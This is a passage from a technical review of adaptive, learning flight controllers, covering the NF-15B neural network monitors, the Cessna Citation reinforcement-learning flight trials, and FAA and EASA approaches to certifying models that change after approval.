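| Altitude | 15,000–35,000 ft | 15,000–35,000 ft |

Crossing any limit returned the aircraft to the conventional control laws. In simulation, the switch came too late to contain the worst failure, in which the research computer suddenly commanded full pitch-up. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll failure, the aircraft never reached the sideways acceleration limit, so the monitor did not disengage the network.

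The team then designed a floating limiter, which checks the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It surrounds the current command with a window that can move only slowly. The command can change at any rate inside the window but cannot go past the edge. If the command stays at the edge, the limiter first stops the network from learning and then disengages the network. This kept the peak in the simulated pitch failure to about 2.3 g.

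The pitch settings for a stabilator locked at trim show how this works. Suppose the window reaches 52 degrees per second squared either side of the current command and can move by 50 each second. If a faulty computer suddenly commands 200, the limiter allows only 52 at first and about 57 a tenth of a second later, and then disengages the network. But a wrong command that grows by 40 each second stays inside the moving window, so the limiter would not react until the command reached the fixed limit of 300, after 7.5 seconds. The aircraft would probably leave its envelope before then.

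The limiter could also be too strict. After a large failure, the network needs to change its commands quickly, and such rapid changes look much like a computer fault. Larson and colleagues report that in some simulated runs, the limiter disengaged the network almost immediately after the largest failures. They gave the limiter separate settings for before a failure, the first three seconds after it, and the time after that. They could do this because they knew when the failure would start and what kind it would be, which nobody would know about real damage.

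The team also had to protect the aircraft's structure, because a jammed surface leads to unusual combinations of surface positions. They inserted a simulated computer fault at every half-second of each planned manoeuvre and generally flew only the manoeuvres in which the predicted load stayed within 80% of the design limit. Bomben and colleagues had hoped to run the load calculation on board as another monitor, but the flight computer had too little memory. They later had to adjust the calculation's limits using flight data, so an onboard version would have needed repeated software changes and retesting.

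### A boundary around familiar data

The limiter checks how fast commands change, but not whether the network is learning the right thing. Researchers at West Virginia University developed three monitors to check this, all for the first-generation learning network.

One monitor checks the data entering the network. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, use support vector data description, which draws the smallest possible sphere around data from normal flight. For recorded points **x**₁ to **x**ₙ, it finds the centre **a** and radius *R* that solve

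$$\min_{R,\,\mathbf a} R^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathbf x_i-\mathbf a\|^2 \le R^2 \ \text{ for every } i$$

In the solution, the centre is a weighted average of the points, **a** = Σα*ᵢ***x***ᵢ*, where the weights α*ᵢ* are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the weights are zero, so the monitor has to store only the points with positive weights. These are called support points, and they lie on the surface of the sphere.

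A plain sphere is often a poor fit, because normal flight data can form curved or separate groups. The researchers therefore measure similarity with a Gaussian function, *K*(**x**, **y**) = exp(−‖**x** − **y**‖²/*s*²), which is 1 for identical points and close to zero for distant ones. A new point **z** counts as familiar if

$$1 - 2\sum_i \alpha_i K(\mathbf z,\mathbf x_i) + \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K(\mathbf x_i,\mathbf x_j) \le R^2$$

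The result depends strongly on the width *s*. Suppose the only recorded pitch rates are −1 and 1 degrees per second, and the current pitch rate is zero. With *s* = 2, the left-hand side is 0.13 and *R*² is 0.32, so zero counts as familiar. With *s* = 1, the values are 0.77 and 0.49, so the monitor raises an alarm even though zero is midway between the recorded values.

Liu and colleagues drew their boundary from 40 seconds of normal flight in an F-15 simulator, or 800 frames of data. Each frame held four sensor readings and three derivative errors. They then tested it on two ten-second runs, each with a failure halfway through. In one, the left stabilator stuck at 3 degrees, and in the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. The novelty score rose after both failures, and more for the damaged aileron. They call the detection "reasonably effective and accurate" but give no false-alarm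 rate, and a single 40-second run covers very little of how a healthy aircraft can fly.

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic, Fuller and colleagues, 2006) extended the method to separate brief disturbances from lasting failures by how long and how strongly the data differ from normal. In tests based on the F-15 system, the extended method filtered out the disturbances and detected the failures.

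### Convergence and confidence

Another monitor checks whether learning is stabilizing. For this monitor, Liu and colleagues built four functions from distances inside the learning network and between the corresponding data. The functions are similar to the Lyapunov function from the X-15 pitch example, which the monitor cannot use because it includes the unknown ideal gain. When the values of the four functions fall, the network is representing its new data better.

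All four stayed low before the failures and spiked at frame 100. They took about 50 frames (2.5 seconds at 20 frames a second) to return to near zero after the stabilator stuck, and longer after the aileron damage. The network needs this time to learn, and meanwhile the researchers have little confidence in its output.

The validity index, the last of the three monitors, gives each output a confidence value. It is for networks that collect data in a buffer and then train on it, whereas the convergence monitor is for networks that learn from a new data point in every control cycle. The 2006 study applied both methods to two simulated failures and analysed how much the outputs varied over time.

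NASA's Ames Research Center developed a related program, the Confidence Tool, which estimates the variance of a network's output as it learns. A small variance suggests a reliable output, and the system could use the estimate to determine when to stop or restart learning. Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot show whether the network has found the best solution or settled on a poorer one. For example, if the right correction is 4 and the network steadily gives values between 1.9 and 2.1, the variance is small even though the output is wrong.

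The F-15 flights show that convergence is also an unreliable guide to safety. During Pilot B's roll oscillation, the roll weights hardly changed, so a convergence monitor on that network could have reported no problem. With the destabilising canards, the weights kept changing even though learning had made the aircraft more stable, so the same monitor might have stopped the learning. These monitor responses are hypothetical, since the monitors were built for a different network, but the flight results are real.

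### Damage or a faulty sensor?

A learning controller has to respond to damage that nobody foresaw, so the data it most needs will look abnormal. A monitor that blocks everything unfamiliar will therefore keep the network from ever helping. But if the monitor blocks only brief disturbances, it will treat a permanent sensor failure as damage and let the network learn from false readings.

Suppose the pilot commands a pitch rate of 4 degrees per second, but the sensor shows only 2. Either a stabilator is stuck and the aircraft really is pitching at half the commanded rate, or the sensor is reading half the true value. The network receives the same error in both cases. Suppose also that it learns to remove this error completely.

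| | Stuck stabilator | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading before learning | 2°/s | 2°/s |
| True pitch rate before learning | 2°/s | 4°/s |
| Sensor reading after learning | 4°/s | 4°/s |
| True pitch rate after learning | 4°/s | 8°/s |

With the stuck stabilator, learning has restored the response the pilot wanted, but with the faulty sensor it has doubled the response of a healthy aircraft. If the monitors receive only the signals in this example, all three give the same results in both cases. The data are equally unfamiliar at first, learning converges equally well, and the final outputs are equally steady. Adjusting the thresholds cannot help because the signals are the same in both cases.

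A faulty sensor can also cause errors in conventional feedback control, which is one reason critical systems carry several copies of each sensor. Learned weights, however, may remain wrong even after the system has switched to a good sensor. Liu and colleagues list sensor failure among the events an adaptive controller may face, but both failures they tested were damage to control surfaces.

To separate the two causes, the monitor needs a measurement that the suspect sensor does not affect. An accelerometer would work here. In a steady pull-up with the wings level, the load in g is

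$$n = 1 + \frac{vq}{g}$$

where *v* is the speed, *q* is the true pitch rate in radians per second and *g* is 9.81 m/s². At the F-15's test speed of about 237 metres per second, a pitch rate of 2 degrees per second gives 1.8 g and one of 4 gives 2.7 g. An accelerometer reading of 2.7 g therefore shows that the pitch-rate sensor is wrong. If the network kept learning from it, the load would rise to 4.4 g, which is still inside the larger flight envelope, so the envelope monitor would not react.

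The aircraft's roll can also help distinguish a single stuck stabilator from a faulty pitch-rate sensor, because only the stuck stabilator directly makes the aircraft roll when the pilot pulls back on the stick. Roll would not identify damage that affects both sides equally, such as the canard failure. Some quantities are harder to cross-check than pitch rate. The NF-15B team was unsure of the quality of its sideslip signal, so it let the pilot choose among four versions.

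If the cause is unclear from the existing measurements, the controller could make small test movements and compare the aircraft's response with the one expected from each possible cause. In the 2003 flight data, the estimator took about four seconds to produce its first valid estimate of the stabilator's effect, even with a manoeuvre designed for the purpose. A badly damaged aircraft may need help sooner than that. One compromise is to let the network act immediately but restrict its authority until an independent check confirms the damage. However, the restriction could make the network less effective. In the stuck-stabilator flights, one of the pitch weights usually reached its limit, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher limit might have let the aircraft follow the pilot's commands more closely.

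## Reinforcement learning that updates in flight on a Cessna Citation

In November 2022, researchers from Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) began testing a controller that started each trial with no model of the aircraft and built one in the air. The F-15's networks, by contrast, corrected a conventional controller that could already fly the aircraft. The researchers flew their controller on PH-LAB, a Cessna Citation II business jet that Delft operates with NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) believe these were the first flights of their kind on an aircraft that meets CS-25, the European certification rules for large aeroplanes.

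The Citation's controller uses a method called incremental approximate dynamic programming. ACAS Xu's designers used dynamic programming to compute a table of scores for every state in advance. The Citation's controller uses a short formula instead of a table and keeps refitting it to recent flight data. The method is incremental because it works with changes in the measurements, which cancels any constant sensor error.

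### Model, cost and command

The controller's task is to follow a commanded pitch or roll rate. The equations below simplify this to keeping the pitch rate *x* at zero. A positive elevator angle *δ* pushes the nose down.

The first step is to fit a local model. Over a few milliseconds, even a complicated aircraft responds almost linearly, so the next change in pitch rate depends on the last change and on how far the elevator has just moved:

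$$\Delta x_{t+1} = F\,\Delta x_t + G\,\Delta\delta_t$$

The controller estimates *F* and *G* by recursive least squares, which corrects the old estimates a little with every new measurement. Write **θ** for the pair (*F*, *G*) and **w** for the pair (Δ*x*, Δ*δ*). If the model's prediction is wrong by *ε*, the update is

$$\boldsymbol\theta \leftarrow \boldsymbol\theta + \frac{\Phi\mathbf w}{\lambda+\mathbf w^{\top}\Phi\,\mathbf w}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \Phi \leftarrow \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\Phi-\frac{\Phi\mathbf w\mathbf w^{\top}\Phi}{\lambda+\mathbf w^{\top}\Phi\,\mathbf w}\right)$$

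The matrix Φ records how uncertain the estimates are. The forgetting factor *λ* is slightly below 1, so older measurements gradually lose their influence.

Next, the controller estimates the future cost of being in a state, which it takes to be *Px*². The constant *Q* sets the penalty for a pitch-rate error, *R* sets the penalty for using the elevator, and the discount factor *γ* reduces the weight of later costs. The new *P* has to satisfy

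$$P_{\text{new}}\,x_t^2 = Q\,x_t^2 + R\,\delta_t^2 + \gamma\,P_{\text{old}}\,x_{t+1}^2$$

Finally, it chooses the elevator movement that minimises the expected cost:

$$\Delta\delta_t = -\,\frac{R\,\delta_{t-1}+\gamma\,G P\,(x_t+F\,\Delta x_t)}{R+\gamma\,G^2P}$$

Suppose the true values are *F* = 0.8 and *G* = −0.5, and the aircraft is pitching up steadily at 2 degrees per second. The controller starts with its estimates of *F* and *G* at zero and a very large Φ, so new measurements almost completely determine the estimates. It moves the elevator by 1 degree, and the pitch rate drops to 1.5. The pitch rate was steady before, so the elevator must have caused the whole change, and the estimate of *G* becomes −0.5. The controller then holds the elevator still. The pitch rate drops by another 0.4, which is 0.8 times the previous change, so the estimate of *F* becomes 0.8.

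The next table shows two updates of *P* and the command after each, with *Q* = 10, *R* = 1, *γ* = 0.4 and an initial *P* of 10.

| | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Latest change in pitch rate (°/s) | 1.5 to 1.1 | 1.1 to 0.57 |
| New *P* | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| Expected pitch rate if the elevator stays still (°/s) | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Elevator movement commanded (°) | +0.43 | −0.46 |
| Resulting pitch rate (°/s) | 0.57 | 0.37 |

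The first command pushes the nose down further. By the second, the rotation has nearly stopped, so the controller eases off to save elevator.

The flight version used matrices because it measured several quantities at once. It updated the model and the command 1,000 times a second. Updates to the cost estimate took more computation and happened only 20 times a second, using data from a longer window. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.4 as the nominal discount factor. A cost five steps ahead then has only 1% of its original weight, so the controller plans for the very near future.

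### When the data mislead the model

A schedule determined when learning started and stopped. In the earlier flights, the controller moved the surfaces in a fixed test pattern for about 20 seconds to fit the model, and the engineers then froze it. The controller followed commands for another 40 seconds, updated its cost estimate during the last five seconds of that period, and flew the rest of the trial with everything fixed. In later flights, the model, cost estimate and commands kept changing after the initial test pattern. The engineers reset everything between trials.

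Unlike the F-15's controller, the Citation's had no dead zone to stop learning when errors were small. The nominal forgetting factor *λ* for pitch is 0.99593, which at 1,000 updates a second gives the model a memory of about a quarter of a second. If the aircraft flies perfectly steadily, **w** is zero and each update divides Φ by *λ*. Φ grows 59-fold in one second and about 3,500-fold in two, after which a little sensor noise can change the estimates drastically. To prevent this, the controller added a small sine wave to its commands for persistent excitation.

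Feedback can also make it impossible to determine *F* and *G* from the measurements. Suppose the controller always moves the elevator by 0.4 times the last change in pitch rate. With the true values, the next change is then 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 times the last one. A model with *F* = 0.4 and *G* = +0.5 also gives 0.6, so it predicts every measurement correctly even though it has the wrong sign for the elevator's effect. Using this *G* in the first command of the example, with *F* still at 0.8, would raise the pitch rate from 1.1 to 1.44 degrees per second when it should fall to 0.57.

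The Citation's controller got the sign wrong in two trials in November 2022. Konatala and colleagues report that it first steered the wrong way, and an abnormal elevator command took the aircraft into an off-nominal flight condition. The errors arose during the fixed test pattern, so feedback cannot have caused them. The researchers suspect sensor noise and delays. The elevator's position reached the computer in under a millisecond, but the pitch rate took about 15 milliseconds. The model updated 1,000 times a second, so it matched each elevator movement with a pitch rate from about 15 steps earlier.

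The cost estimate also failed in these trials because its matrix was no longer positive definite. In the one-dimensional example, this means that *P* was no longer positive, and a *P* close to −10 would make the denominator of the command almost zero and the command very large.

Konatala and colleagues suggest running the model more slowly or penalising estimates with the wrong sign. The penalty would rule out the estimate above that has the elevator working backwards, but not *F* = 0.62 and *G* = −0.05, which also give 0.6 and make the elevator seem a tenth as effective as it is.

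The engineers had a "watchdog" display that compared the model's predictions with the measurements, and they could disengage the controller from a laptop. But accurate predictions don't guarantee good control. In one roll trial, the model predicted the motion well, but the engineers had frozen the controller's parameters before the values settled, and the aircraft drifted out of level flight. In a pitch trial, control was decent despite large prediction errors. A monitor therefore also needs to check the sign and size of *G* and whether the cost matrix is still positive definite.

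### Results of the 36 trials

The controller flew at 91 to 106 metres per second and controlled one axis at a time, using the elevator for pitch and the ailerons and rudder for roll. The computer, not a pilot, gave the controller all its commands. The table groups the 36 trials that Konatala and colleagues list up to December 2023.

| Trials | Number | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch, parameters fixed after training | 7 | 2 |
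| Roll, parameters fixed after training | 3 | 3 |
| Pitch and roll, continuous learning, August 2023 | 11 | 0 |
| Roll, flaps and landing gear set beforehand, December 2023 | 9 | 0 |
| Roll, landing gear or flaps (up to 15°) moved during learning | 4 | 0 |
| Roll, flaps moved to 40° during learning | 2 | 2 |

Roll was harder because the Citation slowly banks away from level flight if nothing corrects it. The original aileron test pattern made this worse, and the aircraft had already banked too far when the controller took over. Continuous learning worked much better, but by then the engineers had also improved the test pattern, so the table overstates the benefit of continuous learning alone. Some of the responses counted as successes oscillated.

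The trials in which the flaps moved during learning came closest to testing an unexpected change in flight. Extending the flaps to 15 degrees did not visibly affect how well the aircraft followed its roll commands. Both attempts to extend them further to 40 degrees failed, and the researchers give no cause. The controller had coped with 40-degree flaps, with slight oscillation, when the pilots set them before learning began. Konatala and colleagues say they demonstrated adaptation to different configurations, but for changes made during learning, the results support this only when the change is small.

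Even for small changes, it is unclear how much the learning helped. The controller's parameters differed most from their normal values with the flaps at 40 degrees, which suggests that the controller adapted. But the team did not fly the same changes with the parameters frozen, and ordinary feedback might have handled 15 degrees of flap just as well.

The team left four of its 15 requirements untested: coping with wind and turbulence, limits on overshoot and response time, recovery from an engine failure, and handling qualities. Before the flights, they used a search program to find the combination of modelling errors, of up to 10% in damping and control effectiveness, that gave the worst performance in simulation. They then retuned the controller for that case. This search is a tougher test than random simulation, but it doesn't prove that the controller is stable.

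Research on the Citation II has continued at Delft, where Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026) studied hybrid reinforcement learning for the aircraft's flight control system in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*.

### Limiting what may change

The Citation's controller can revise everything it has learned. Neural-Fly, a drone controller from Caltech published in 2022, restricts learning to a few numbers. It estimates the force of the wind on the drone as

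$$f = a_1\varphi_1(x)+a_2\varphi_2(x)+\dots+a_n\varphi_n(x)$$

A neural network computes the functions *φ* from the drone's state. Engineers train this network on earlier flights and then freeze it, so only the coefficients *a* change during flight.

This allows some guarantees that hold after every update. If there are three functions with values between −1 and 1, and the designer limits each coefficient to 2 newtons, the correction can never exceed 6 newtons, whatever the drone learns. The correction is also linear in the coefficients, so engineers can adapt the Lyapunov proof from the X-15 pitch example. The adapted proof bounds the tracking error, and the bound depends on how well the best possible coefficients match the real force. If a damaged propeller produces a force unlike any combination of the frozen functions, the bound may be too large to be useful.

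Saj, Benedict and colleagues (2026) also adapt a controller to a real aircraft with simple corrections. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, they fit a linear calibration and a thrust correction to a few seconds of flight data. On a very small quadrotor carrying extra mass, lopsided loads or a load on a string, their controller followed its path much better than the alternatives they tested.

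A third approach retrains the whole network, but only on cases a monitor has flagged. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) train a controller together with a second network, the certificate *B*, which should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Wherever *B* is not negative, it must also meet the barrier condition from the dive example with *γ* = 1, which means the sum of *B* and its rate of change must not be negative. If *B* drops from 2 to 1.7 in a tenth of a second, its rate is −3 per second and the sum is −1, so the monitor flags the state even though the aircraft is still safe. Retraining on the flagged states then changes both networks.

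Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original controller kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining it on states the certificate flagged raised this to 99.13%, compared with 96.61% for a simple monitor that flagged only states that were already unsafe. The certificate did better with fewer flagged states, 548 against 878, probably because it also flagged the situations that led to unsafe states.

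The repaired drone still spent an average of about one second of each two-minute flight in an unsafe state. Its certificate was always non-negative, so the certificate must have classified those states as safe. Yu and colleagues say their method guarantees nothing about the repaired controller, which could be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend starting with a controller that is already safe at least 90% of the time.

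| | Citation controller | Neural-Fly | Policy repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Local model, cost estimate and resulting commands | A few coefficients | Any weight in the controller and certificate |
| When it changes | Throughout the flight | Throughout the flight | After a batch of monitored runs |
| What can still be proved after a change | The command minimises the estimated cost, if *P* is positive | Limits on the correction and, under stated assumptions, on the error | Nothing without a new proof |

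The guarantee for the Citation controller is weak because it applies only to the estimated cost. If *G* has the wrong sign, the controller chooses the best command for an aircraft whose elevator works in reverse. Policy repair suits in-service updates better than learning in service because it gives engineers time to test the new version before anyone flies it.

### Forgetting how to fly slowly

A network that keeps learning may get worse in conditions it has not encountered recently, because the same weights affect its behaviour in many conditions. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a controller's gain is *w*₀ + *w*₁*s*, where *s* is 1 at low speed and 2 at high speed. With weights of 3 and −1, the gain is 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed, and we assume both are correct. If learning at high speed then raises *w*₀ to 4, the low-speed gain becomes 3, even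 though the correct value there is still 2.

Now damage changes the right gain at high speed to 1.5, and the aircraft spends the next hour in fast cruise. Ordinary gradient learning changes the weights to 3.1 and −0.8. This corrects the high-speed gain, so a monitor that checks only current performance would show only improvement. But the low-speed gain has risen to 2.3. If 2 is still right at low speed, the controller will over-correct by 15% when the aircraft slows down to land.

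Two common remedies are replay, which mixes stored data from earlier conditions into the training, and penalising any change to the weights.

| Method | High-speed gain (should be 1.5) | Low-speed gain (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Penalty on changing the weights | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Replay of old low-speed data | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The penalty in this example halves the forgetting but also the learning. Replay looks ideal because the damage did not change the correct low-speed gain. If the damage had raised the correct gain to 3, the stored data would hold the controller's gain at 2, further from correct than the 2.3 from ordinary learning. The stored data come from an undamaged aircraft, and there is no way to check whether they still apply until the aircraft flies at low speed again.

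Another safeguard is to keep an old copy of the network. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023), from the US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center, describes networks with two sets of weights. One set keeps learning while the other stays in reserve. The new weights replace the reserve set only if they meet the safety and performance standards and the reserve set either fails them or performs worse. The system can also require a person's approval. A monitor uses a stored set of test data to check for forgetting. For an aircraft, that data would have to cover slow flight even after hours of cruise.

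Goodman and colleagues tested their system on images of rotated digits. A network trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees recognised every digit at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining extended the usable range when the rotation increased slowly, but made little difference when it increased quickly. The tests measured how well the network adapted to new images but not how well it retained what it had learned before. A controller is also harder to check with stored data than an image classifier, because its commands affect the measurements it receives next. Engineers would have to simulate whole manoeuvres, and after damage they would need an accurate model of the damaged aircraft.

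The Citation's controller has little earlier learning to lose, because its model relies on the last fraction of a second and every trial started with nothing learned. As a result, it needed 20 to 25 seconds of test movements before it could fly the aircraft. An airliner on final approach, descending at 3.5 metres per second, would drop 70 to nearly 90 metres in that time.

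## How the FAA and EASA treat models that change after approval

The Citation researchers could fly a controller that learned in the air because a test crew watched it and could switch it off. An airline would need approval to fly the same controller, and neither the FAA nor EASA has a way to grant it yet. Both regulators are preparing to accept frozen models, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. Both also expect a manufacturer to show again that a model is safe after retraining it.

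### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned AI, because they require a system to do its job without unacceptable hazards but don't prescribe how it is built. The designer assures the model before it enters service. After approval, the aircraft's continued operational safety programme covers the model and provides a process for finding and correcting problems in service. A designer may use recorded flights to retrain the model, but must also assure the new version.

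The same programme covers changes in the world around a frozen model. For example, if an airport repainted its runway markings in a new style, a frozen network could start making mistakes. The FAA would handle this as it handles any case where a system meets conditions its designer did not plan for.

Designers can use in-service data to find a model's errors quickly, but the work of assuring each correction limits how often they can issue one. The FAA therefore wants assurance methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions, though its roadmap doesn't describe any.

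Learning AI changes during operation, so nobody can assure each new version beforehand. The FAA concludes that assurance has to cover the learning itself. It warns that a system may adapt in ways that make it worse, or learn something that is wrong or does not apply in other situations. New regulations might require active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

Active monitoring could resemble the safety trips on the X-62A, whose limits do not depend on an agent's weights. It is harder to see how recurrent certification would work. If a network changes its weights on every flight, the version that passes an annual test is gone by the second flight. Regulators accept that airline pilots also change between regular checks, but examiners have long experience of how people's skills fade and no comparable experience with networks. The FAA also advises against treating AI as a person,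 because this blurs who is responsible. It holds the designer responsible for how the system performs, which for learning AI would include its performance with weights the designer has never seen.

The FAA gives low priority to learning AI, which keeps learning in operation. In 2024, it thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned AI, which is fixed after training, might be possible in three to five years. It expected learning AI to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

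The FAA also planned to draft a policy statement and a policy memo on AI by the end of 2024, and to issue position papers on particular uses in early 2026. The 2024 roadmap appears to be the latest version. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, but it covers only open consultations, so the FAA may have issued something earlier.

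For now, the FAA works out its requirements project by project in issue papers, which record how an applicant will show that a novel system meets the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an approved issue paper for Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, a small neural network that suggests an altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The network got no concession for being only one component of a larger system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's first approvals will focus on models that stay the same once deployed.

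Research has started on more critical functions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses a framework called Overarching Properties, which the FAA has been exploring with NASA. The designer has to argue that the specified behaviour is the right one (intent), that the system delivers it (correctness), and that nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring. AIA, the US aerospace industry association, prefers new regulations only where existing ones leave a gap.

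### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA began with general guidance and is now turning it into rules. Issue 02 of its concept paper (2024) covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them. Level 3 is advanced automation. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. However, it can apply the objectives to a project through a Certification Review Item, which works much like an FAA issue paper.

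Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's initial limits, which allow only applications with no level A or B items in their learned parts, and only models trained offline by supervised learning. These limits rule out any learned inner-loop controller whose failure could destroy an airliner. They also rule out Marquis and Farhood's frozen network for the damaged aeroplane, because it was trained by reinforcement learning.

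Under the concept paper, engineers keep training separate from operation, and the model that flies is static. They must be able to trace that model back through the training runs to the raw data. If they change the processor or development tools, they must do an impact analysis to find out which objectives to meet again, because the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. EASA also wants the aircraft to record data for monitoring whether people are using the system safely, continuing the safety assessment, and investigating accidents.

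In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA hopes to extend the framework later to parts of aviation that the act does not name. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying the proposal sets boundaries by "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems" and by initially limiting how critical a system may be. The comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA has not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

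In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. The consultation ended on 12 August. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in service. Adding reinforcement learning does not necessarily open the way to it, because engineers can train a network with reinforcement learning and then freeze it like any other. Issue 03 could therefore help a controller like Marquis and Farhood's without helping the Citation's.

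The first issue of SAE International & EUROCAE's joint standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), also excludes models that adapt. It covers only models trained by supervised learning, up to level C. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which leaves no category for a model that drifts from one state to the other. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and plans to analyze what reinforcement learning would require, with that analysis due by mid-2027.

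| Document | Models covered | Learning in service | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, version I | Learned AI first | Research topic | Published July 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Supervised, trained offline, no level A or B | Outside the initial limits | Published 2024, not binding |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Level 1 and 2 systems, limited criticality | Barred if safety-related | Comments closed March 2026 |
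| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 | Not mentioned in the announcement | Consultation closed August 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324, issue 1 | Supervised, non-adaptive, up to level C | Excluded | Draft, target December 2026 |

EASA worries that the standard will come too late for the new rules. The FAA objects that it focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA's objection matters for retraining because a manufacturer that follows the same approved process with new data could claim that little has changed, but the FAA wants measurements of the model that will fly.

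### One retrained network under existing rules

Suppose 200 aircraft carry the same taxiing network, approved for use between 9:00 and 14:00. In their first December, recordings show that the network estimates position poorly from 13:00 onward because the low sun casts long shadows. The manufacturer tells operators to stop using the system at noon each day and retrains the network with December images.

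The manufacturer then has to classify the change. US rules define a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must submit evidence to the FAA to get approval. The retraining is meant to make the system more reliable, so it would be hard to present as minor.

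EASA's guidance on classifying changes has a possible loophole. It generally treats a change to level A or B software as major, unless the change only varies a parameter within a range the manufacturer has already verified. Network weights are parameters, and the new ones may well lie in the same numerical range as the old. But the manufacturer verified only one set of weights, not the whole range. In the seven-weight rudder example, changing one weight from −5 to −4 was enough to push the aircraft the wrong way in a slow yaw.

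Next, an impact analysis works out what else the new weights affect.

| Part of the system | Effect of retraining | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Any estimate may change, in any light | Test again across the whole ODD |
| ODD | Now includes low winter sun | Show that the training data represent it |
| Map of sensitive areas on the lens | Dirt may matter in different places | Repeat the analysis |
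| Limits on internal values | Old averages no longer apply | Recalculate and count false alarms |
| Satellite cross-check, steering rule, backup | None directly | Test together with the new network |

The question of how much of this a small retraining needs is an old one. AVSI set out to answer it in the project behind its 2020 report, asking when retraining is necessary and how much is required after a change to the sensors or the network's structure. The FAA's call for proportional methods suggests that the question was still open in 2024.

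The engineers can organise the new tests around six characteristics that the FAA has described to industry, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data. They should compare the two versions trip by trip, because new failures may not show up in the totals. Suppose the old network failed on 20 of 1,000 simulated trips and the new one fails on 10. If the new one fixed 18 of the old failures, 2 remain and the other 8 are on trips that the old network completed safely. The failure rate has halved, but the engineers need to know whether those 8 new failures have something in common.

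If the engineers retrain again and the new network completes all of 3,000 trips that the old one completed, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such trips. At three minutes each, the 3,000 trips take 150 hours on one computer. The engineers also need fresh trips for each attempt, because if they keep adjusting the network until it passes the same 3,000, the result is weak evidence of how it will perform on others.

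After approval, the new network gets its own part number. Operators install it over several weeks, during which two approved versions are in service, and records show which aircraft has which. If the new version turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer can find every affected aircraft and put the old version back. Manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA, including flight-control faults that interfere with normal control, within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, if it finds that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, which is easy to show when their networks have identical weights.

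### Two hundred aircraft that each learn

If each aircraft adjusted its own network as it taxied, using an accurate satellite position as the right answer, aircraft at different bases would come to respond differently to the same runway. After a winter, an aircraft based in Helsinki would have adapted to snow and dim light, and one in Madrid to hard shadows. A pilot used to one could misjudge the other, and an aircraft that moved from Helsinki to Madrid might have lost its earlier ability to deal with shadows.

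The problem arises before the change is classified, because neither network matches the approved type design any more. Counting every adjustment as a design change would be unworkable, since the F-15's networks updated 80 times a second, or 288,000 times an hour. Even counting only one new version per flight, 200 aircraft that each make five flights a day would produce 1,000 versions a day. Running the 150-hour test on all of them would keep 6,250 computers busy around the clock. Each aircraft would also have to wait for the result before its next flight, or fly with an untested version.

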